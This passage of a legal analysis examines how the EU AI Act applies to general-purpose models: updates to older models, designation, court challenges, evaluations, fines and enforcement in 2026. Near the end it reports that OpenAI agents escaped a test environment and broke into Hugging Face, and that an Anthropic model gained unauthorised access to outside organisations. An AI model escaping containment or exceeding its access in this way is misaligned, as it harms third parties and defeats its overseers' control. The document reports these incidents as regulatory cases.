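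In its April 2025 consultation draft, the AI Office originally proposed treating a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold. That limit was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties and 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties, based on the lower threshold then proposed for general-purpose models. The reinforcement learning in the example used ten times the higher figure, so it would have produced a new model and the delay would not have applied.

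The Commission dropped this limit from the final Guidelines. It explains in its FAQ that providers constantly make small changes to released models and often make larger ones, and that it is currently hard to say which changes should count. Treating everything from one pre-training run as one model gives providers legal certainty.

Even a pre-training run can be hard to identify. If a company trains its 2024 weights on trillions of new tokens, that training follows the old run but could also count as a large pre-training run of its own. A provider that wants to rely on the delay should keep records showing which run each version came from.

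### GPT-5 and other close cases

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the new rules took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) treats it as a new model and criticises OpenAI for publishing only a very brief description of its training data instead of a proper summary.

The criticism is fair if GPT-5 had its own large pre-training run. If OpenAI made it by further training a model that was already on the EU market, the summary is not due until August 2027. The release date and the new name do not show how OpenAI made it.

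The same problem affects later releases. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from August 2026, OpenAI had published a training summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. The missing summary may be a breach, but a single summary might cover both if they are versions of one model, and OpenAI could claim the later deadline for older models if Sol descends from one released before August 2025. A complainant cannot tell whether either is the case, whereas the Commission can ask OpenAI for the training history.

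### Does the delay reward companies for updating old models?

A company with a strong older model can keep improving it and put off safety evaluations and incident reporting, while a competitor that trains an equally capable model from scratch must meet every obligation immediately. Both models pose the same risks to people. The rule also favours established companies, because a company that entered the market after August 2025 has no older model to build on.

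Another objection is legal, since a court might see no reason to treat a provider's overhaul of its own model differently from modifications by other companies. Recital 97 says that models may be modified or fine-tuned "into new models", and does not limit this to outside companies. The European Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general guide to EU product rules, also accepts that a product may count as new after important changes. The Commission cites both in its Guidelines when it discusses modifications by other companies.

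The best reply comes from Article 111(2), which ends the protection for older high-risk systems when their design changes significantly. The drafters set no such condition for models and chose a fixed end date instead. The advantage is therefore temporary, with about eight months left as of December 2026, and a company loses it earlier if it needs a new base model to keep up with its rivals.

The Commission's reading is defensible, but hard to justify for a model that received most of its training after the rules began to apply. The dropped limit would have dealt with that case without much reducing legal certainty, at least for the systemic-risk duties, because providers near the compute threshold have to count their computation anyway.

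### Modification by another company

An independent company that modifies an older model heavily enough becomes the provider of a new model with its own release date. The modification must normally use more than a third of the original training compute. A company that releases such a model in 2026 gets no delay. Clifford Chance reaches the same conclusion but expects the principle to raise questions in practice.

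Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published shortly before the Guidelines, argues that the delay should extend to every modified version of an older model, whoever makes it. The law firm thought it would be "farcical" if a minor tweak triggered duties while the whole original model had none. It also warned that private claimants could sue the modifying company while the original provider was still protected, and that small firms would bear much of the burden.

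The one-third criterion resolves most of this, since it excludes minor changes and few small firms could afford a modification that large. The firm also argues, more convincingly, that a company cannot properly explain its changes to a model's architecture if the original provider has not yet had to document that architecture. For the ordinary duties, the Commission limits the required documentation to the modification itself. But the AI Office stated in its consultation draft that a company modifying a model with systemic risk would have to assess the whole model anew, using whatever information was available. The company may have to do this in 2026, a year before the original provider has to document anything.

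Suppose someone adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 to an older model trained with 2.4 × 10^25. If the original provider does this, it does not have to meet the duties until August 2027, but an independent company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties immediately. This holds even if the original model's classification is on hold until 2027, because under the Guidelines a model that starts from existing weights inherits the compute used to train them. The total is therefore 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies.

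If the modification falls short of the one-third mark, normally nobody owes any Chapter V duties for the modified model until August 2027.

### Retraining and missing records

Some providers trained their models years before the rules existed and cannot redo that work. In paragraph 111 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that it does not require them to retrain a model, or to make it "unlearn" data (remove that data's influence), in any of these situations:

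- it is not possible to do this for past actions;
- some information about the training data is not available;
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its training summary. The European Commission also accepts gaps in the summary if the provider discloses and justifies them and has made its best efforts to fill them. According to Clifford Chance, the Commission asks providers in its template to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A provider that scraped the web in 2022 without recording how much it took from each site cannot produce that ranking and would have to explain why.

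This relief is not in the Act, so a court could take a stricter view. It is also harder to justify when a provider gathers new data for a 2026 update, because by then the provider knew which records it would need. The provider has to make its disclosures in two copyright and transparency documents, so the Commission was probably not thinking of the systemic-risk duties. If an older model can give dangerous help with biology, its provider may not have to retrain it, but from August 2027 the provider must reduce the risk another way, such as by adding filters.

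The provider of a closed model can also withdraw it before the deadline. Neither Article 111(3) nor the Guidelines mention withdrawn models, but there would be little point in evaluating a model that nobody can use. Withdrawal doesn't help the developer of an open model such as V3 or the smallest ESM3, because copies will still be in use after August 2027.

### Four older models compared

The table shows how these rules would apply to four invented models, all first released in the EU in March 2025, assuming that the Commission is right about updated versions and that a designation does not shorten the delay.

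| Model | Duties before 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model C**: trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and never changed | None yet, although the model is already above the threshold | Ordinary and extra duties; the provider should have notified the Commission by this date and can argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced |
| **Model D**: trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP; the Commission designates it on the criteria in June 2026 | None yet, though the model belongs on the public list; on the immediate reading, the extra duties start in June 2026 | Ordinary and extra duties |
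| **Model E**: trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP; its provider trains it further in June 2026, to 1.4 × 10^25 | None yet, for the old version or the new one; if a court treated the update as a new model, all duties would apply from its release | Ordinary and extra duties; the provider should have notified the Commission by this date |
| **Model F**: trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP; another company adds 1.2 × 10^25 and releases the result in June 2026 | Original provider: none yet. Modifying company: ordinary and extra duties for its own version, including notification, with exposure to fines from 2 August 2026 | Both companies owe ordinary and extra duties, each for its own version |

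## How can a designation be contested and enforced?

A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong to designate its model has about ten weeks to sue. If the designation was right but has become outdated, the provider can ask for a reassessment, at the earliest six months after the designation. The extra duties normally continue in the meantime.

### Reassessment

Under Article 52(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider of a model designated on the criteria may request reassessment but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least six more months before asking again. The article sets no new waiting period after the Commission declines to reassess, so the provider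 could apparently try again as soon as it had new reasons.

The provider of the hypothetical Model A, designated on 15 March 2027, could request reassessment from 15 September 2027. If the Commission decided on 15 January 2028 to keep the designation, the provider could ask again from 15 July 2028. Article 52(5) sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

On a strict reading, the word "new" in Article 52(5) excludes a mistake that was made in the designation but discovered later. For example, the Commission might have counted some of Model A's business users twice because they reached the model through two cloud platforms. If the provider noticed this in August 2027, its evidence would be new, but the mistake would date from the designation. The Commission could still correct the decision, since EU law generally lets an institution withdraw a burdensome decision that turns out to be mistaken,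 but the provider could not count on it doing so.

### Can an overtaken model leave the class?

A model designated on the Annex XIII criteria can probably lose its designation. On reassessment, the Commission has to ask whether the model still presents systemic risks under those criteria, and it accepts in its Guidelines that the threshold for high-impact capabilities is not fixed. A model that was close to the frontier in March 2027 may be far behind it 18 months later, which is a new and objective reason for reassessment.

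The provider would have to rely on capabilities and user numbers, because the model's parameters, training data and compute do not shrink. If the model still had tens of millions of users, the Commission might keep the designation because of the model's reach, and the provider could then dispute whether reach alone is enough. A provider that has kept improving the model has a weaker case, because the Commission treats the updated version as the same model and the provider can't point to the poor scores of a version it has replaced.

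A provider designated for failure to notify cannot rely on Article 52(5). It could send a late notification with arguments against classification, since Article 52(2) does not expressly require the notification to be on time, but the Commission might answer that it had already decided the matter. The provider could also ask the Commission to repeal the designation, but no provision requires the Commission to respond within a set time.

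There is a decent argument that such a model leaves the class without any decision. On the Commission's reading, the model entered because it matched the most advanced models, so it should leave once it no longer does. But the compute presumption still applies, and the Act gives the provider no procedure for rebutting it later. A provider that stopped evaluating its model would risk a fine on an untested theory, so it should first ask the AI Office for a written answer.

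The gap looks more like an oversight than an intended punishment, because it also affects providers that notified on time. The Commission could partly fill it by explaining in the Guidelines how a provider can show that its model has fallen behind.

### Going to court

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the provider ask the General Court to annul a designation. The provider has two months from the day it is notified of the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. For Model A, the deadline is 25 May 2027, almost four months before the provider can request reassessment. A provider that waits for a reassessment before going to court therefore loses the chance to challenge the original decision.

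The provider can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. The losing party can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on questions of law.

Challenging a designation in court does not suspend it. The provider has to apply for suspension separately and show that its case is arguable, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public's. After Amazon was designated under the Digital Services Act, the President of the General Court suspended its duty to publish an archive of its advertisements in September 2023, but the Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed the order six months later. An AI provider would struggle to show that testing its model or reporting incidents causes irreparable harm. It might have a better case against an order to withdraw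 the model.

The court would examine some parts of a designation more closely than others. It decides for itself whether "or an impact" allows the Commission to rely on reach alone, because that is a question of law. It can also check a compute total against the provider's records. But it would normally intervene in the Commission's technical judgement of how near a model is to the frontier only if the Commission had made a manifest error.

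Even under limited review, judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion, as the Court of Justice held in the merger case *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). A designation that relied on two benchmarks supporting it and ignored five others could fail that test. The court would also closely examine the provider's hearing and the Commission's stated reasons, because procedure matters more when judges defer on substance.

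The closest precedents concern large platforms, which the Commission designates under the DSA by their number of users. The online shop Zalando challenged its designation, claiming about 30 million users, but it could not tell which customers had seen other sellers' listings. The General Court therefore accepted a figure of more than 83 million and dismissed the challenge, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). The General Court dismissed Amazon's challenge two months later, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025) reports. Both companies said they would appeal.

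Following the Zalando judgment, a court may accept the Commission's larger number if a provider's records cannot separate the businesses that used its model from those that merely had access to it. The comparison is less useful for the rest of Annex XIII, because Zalando's case concerned a fixed threshold, whereas a designation on the criteria involves weighing seven factors that have no set weights. That gives the provider more to challenge, but it also gives the Commission more discretion.

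Zalando sued on 27 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Filed lawsuit against the European Commission's designation of Zalando*, and waited more than 26 months for the judgment. At that pace, a case that Model A's provider filed in May 2027 would end in the summer of 2029. The model would probably be obsolete by then, but the judgment would still matter for any fine.

If the court annulled Model A's designation, the extra duties would lose their legal basis from the start. Annulment might have much less effect on Model B, the hypothetical model designated for failure to notify, because the Commission believes that the provider's duties come from the model's capabilities. If the court annulled that decision only because the Commission had withheld a document, the model's capabilities would not change, so on the Commission's reading the provider would still have the same duties.

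### Requests for information

The Commission can use its enforcement powers against providers of any general-purpose AI model, but some powers are wider for models with systemic risk. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

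This power works well for finding models that providers failed to notify to the Commission. The Commission can ask how much compute a company used and how it counted, because the answer shows whether the company had to notify. It is less clear whether the Commission can demand user numbers for a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP just to decide whether to designate it. The provider may be complying with every duty, so there may be no breach to investigate.

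The scientific panel offers a way around the problem. The Commission can request information that the panel needs for its tasks, and those tasks include advising on which models have systemic risk.

### Evaluations

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model after consulting the AI Board. The Office may do so to check a provider's compliance if the information it requested was insufficient, or to investigate EU-level systemic risks from a model already classified as posing systemic risk. Neither ground clearly covers testing a model without that classification to see whether it meets the criteria for designation.

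This limit matters less than it seems for a released model, because the AI Office can buy access like any other customer, or download the weights if they are public, and run its own benchmarks. It needs Article 92 mainly to examine what customers can't access, such as the model without its safeguards or a version that the provider uses only internally.

The European Commission has adopted the detailed rules that Articles 92 and 101 required. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules let the Commission request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off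 logging, so that the provider cannot watch how its model is being tested.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months, which may rule out some of the most experienced evaluators. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

### Orders to reduce risks or withdraw a model

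Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can "request" measures from a provider, but the word is misleading because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The table shows how this power and the others apply to a released model before and after it enters the systemic-risk class.

| Power | Ordinary model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | To check compliance, or because the scientific panel needs it | The same, including the documentation required by Article 55 |
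| Evaluate the model | Only to check compliance, if the information requested was insufficient | Also to investigate systemic risks |
| Require compliance with Articles 53 and 54 | Yes | Yes |
| Require measures to reduce risk | Only if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level | The same condition, but the Commission has an extra ground for carrying out the evaluation |
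| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Yes, where necessary and appropriate | Yes, where necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the provider | For breaches of the ordinary duties, or of the duty to cooperate with the Commission | Also for breaches of Article 55 |

The first kind of measure in Article 93 covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the extra duties. The Commission therefore cannot use that provision to order a provider to start evaluating its model or reporting incidents. It can fine the provider for failing to do so, or carry out its own evaluation of the model and then require safeguards. The omission is strange, since the extra duties are the ones a regulator would most want to enforce quickly.

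The Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the Act sets no other specific condition. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to explain why filters or access limits were not enough. For open weights, it would have to explain what a recall could achieve once copies are in circulation.

Before requiring any measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risks, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. This could suit a newly designated provider that needs a few months to finish its evaluations. A binding timetable gives both sides more certainty than an informal agreement to wait.

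Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also cites the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which apply to model providers with any necessary adaptations. These rights include at least ten working days to respond before the authority takes a measure, except in urgent cases.

The implementing regulation adds a faster power for when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. The Commission can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a provisional finding that the provider broke the Act. A provider could object that Articles 92 and 101 call for procedural rules from the Commission, not a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. The provider's objection seems fairly strong against interim measures that go beyond what Article 93 allows.

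### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission must keep the amount proportionate.

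The Commission can fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, which makes the backdating of duties less harsh. A provider that underestimated its compute using an approved method may have owed the extra duties since release, but it was hardly negligent if it kept proper records and had no reason to doubt its estimate. This defence would not be available to a provider that never counted its compute.

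Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The written reply can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file. When setting the fine, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments under the Code of Practice.

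Courts review fines much more closely than designations. The Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over the amount of a fine and can cancel, reduce or increase it, so a provider that challenges a fine risks a higher one.

### Can a fine cover the period before August 2026?

When the Commission designated Model B in March 2027, the provider's notification was 576 days late, but the Commission had been able to impose fines for only the last 225 of those days.

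In paragraph 115 of its Guidelines, the European Commission says it will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date" (2 August 2026). This covers Model B's provider, which had still not notified the Commission. The wording also suggests that a company that notified in June 2026, ten months late, would not be fined for the delay.

The Guidelines do not specify whether the 351 days before 2 August 2026 can increase Model B's fine. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing conduct that was not an offence at the time, or imposing a heavier penalty than applied then. EU courts apply these principles to large competition fines and would probably apply them here.

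The Commission would be wise to base the amount of any fine only on what happened from 2 August 2026. It could argue that the duty to notify already existed in August 2025, so the provider was breaking the law and knew from the published Act that fines were coming. But the provider has the better argument, because Article 113 expressly delayed Article 101, which provides for these fines, until a year after the rest of the penalties chapter began to apply. No fine was available during that year. The provider's earlier silence could still serve as evidence that its later failure to notify was negligent.

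The European Court of Human Rights allows some flexibility for offences that continue after the law changes. In *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015), it accepted a conviction under a new law that included acts committed before the law took effect, partly because those acts were already punishable under the old law. The silence of Model B's provider was not punishable during its first year, so that year does not meet this condition.

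The provider could go further and argue that its failure to notify began and ended when the two weeks ran out in August 2025, before fines were possible. EU merger law gives this argument some support. In *Marine Harvest v Commission* (2017), the General Court treated failing to notify a merger as a breach that happens at a single moment, and going ahead without approval as one that continues.

The Commission can answer that the duty to notify does not lapse after two weeks, because a notification stays useful for as long as the model is in use. That seems more convincing to me than the comparison with mergers, but the question is unsettled.

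Even if the provider won this point, it could not avoid a fine altogether. Its failures to evaluate the model, manage its risks and report the October 2026 death all continued or occurred after fines became possible. The Commission can also ask the provider now how much compute it used, and a false answer would be a new breach regardless of what happened in 2025.

Under its implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, this period starts only when the breach ends, so a provider cannot avoid a fine by staying silent until the period runs out. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

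### Enforcement since August 2026

According to the European Commission's FAQ, the AI Office may use its formal powers when technical dialogues with providers are not enough. Mätzler reports that the Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and that it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. The Office must therefore have a working list of these providers, even though the public list is missing.

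The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on models. These channels could be particularly useful for released models, because an employee may know that a company left part of its training out of the compute total, and a customer may be the first to discover what a model can do with the right tools.

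Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first big test of enforcement. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick.

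The AI Office then sent both companies requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission, the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether this affected the EU, and explain how they had since changed their risk assessment and security.

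Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The Commission might still argue that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. The research exemption would not be an obstacle if a released model caused harm while customers were using it, so the AI Office may be better placed to act on released models than its first cases suggest.

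The requests show that the AI Office can question large providers in detail and draw on the panel's expertise within months of an incident. They show much less about whether it is ready to designate a model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models almost certainly exceed the compute threshold, so the Commission did not need to designate them before asking about systemic risks. The questions it has described concern containment and security. To designate an efficient model below the threshold, it would also have to collect user numbers and compare the model with the most advanced ones, probably without an incident to prompt this work.
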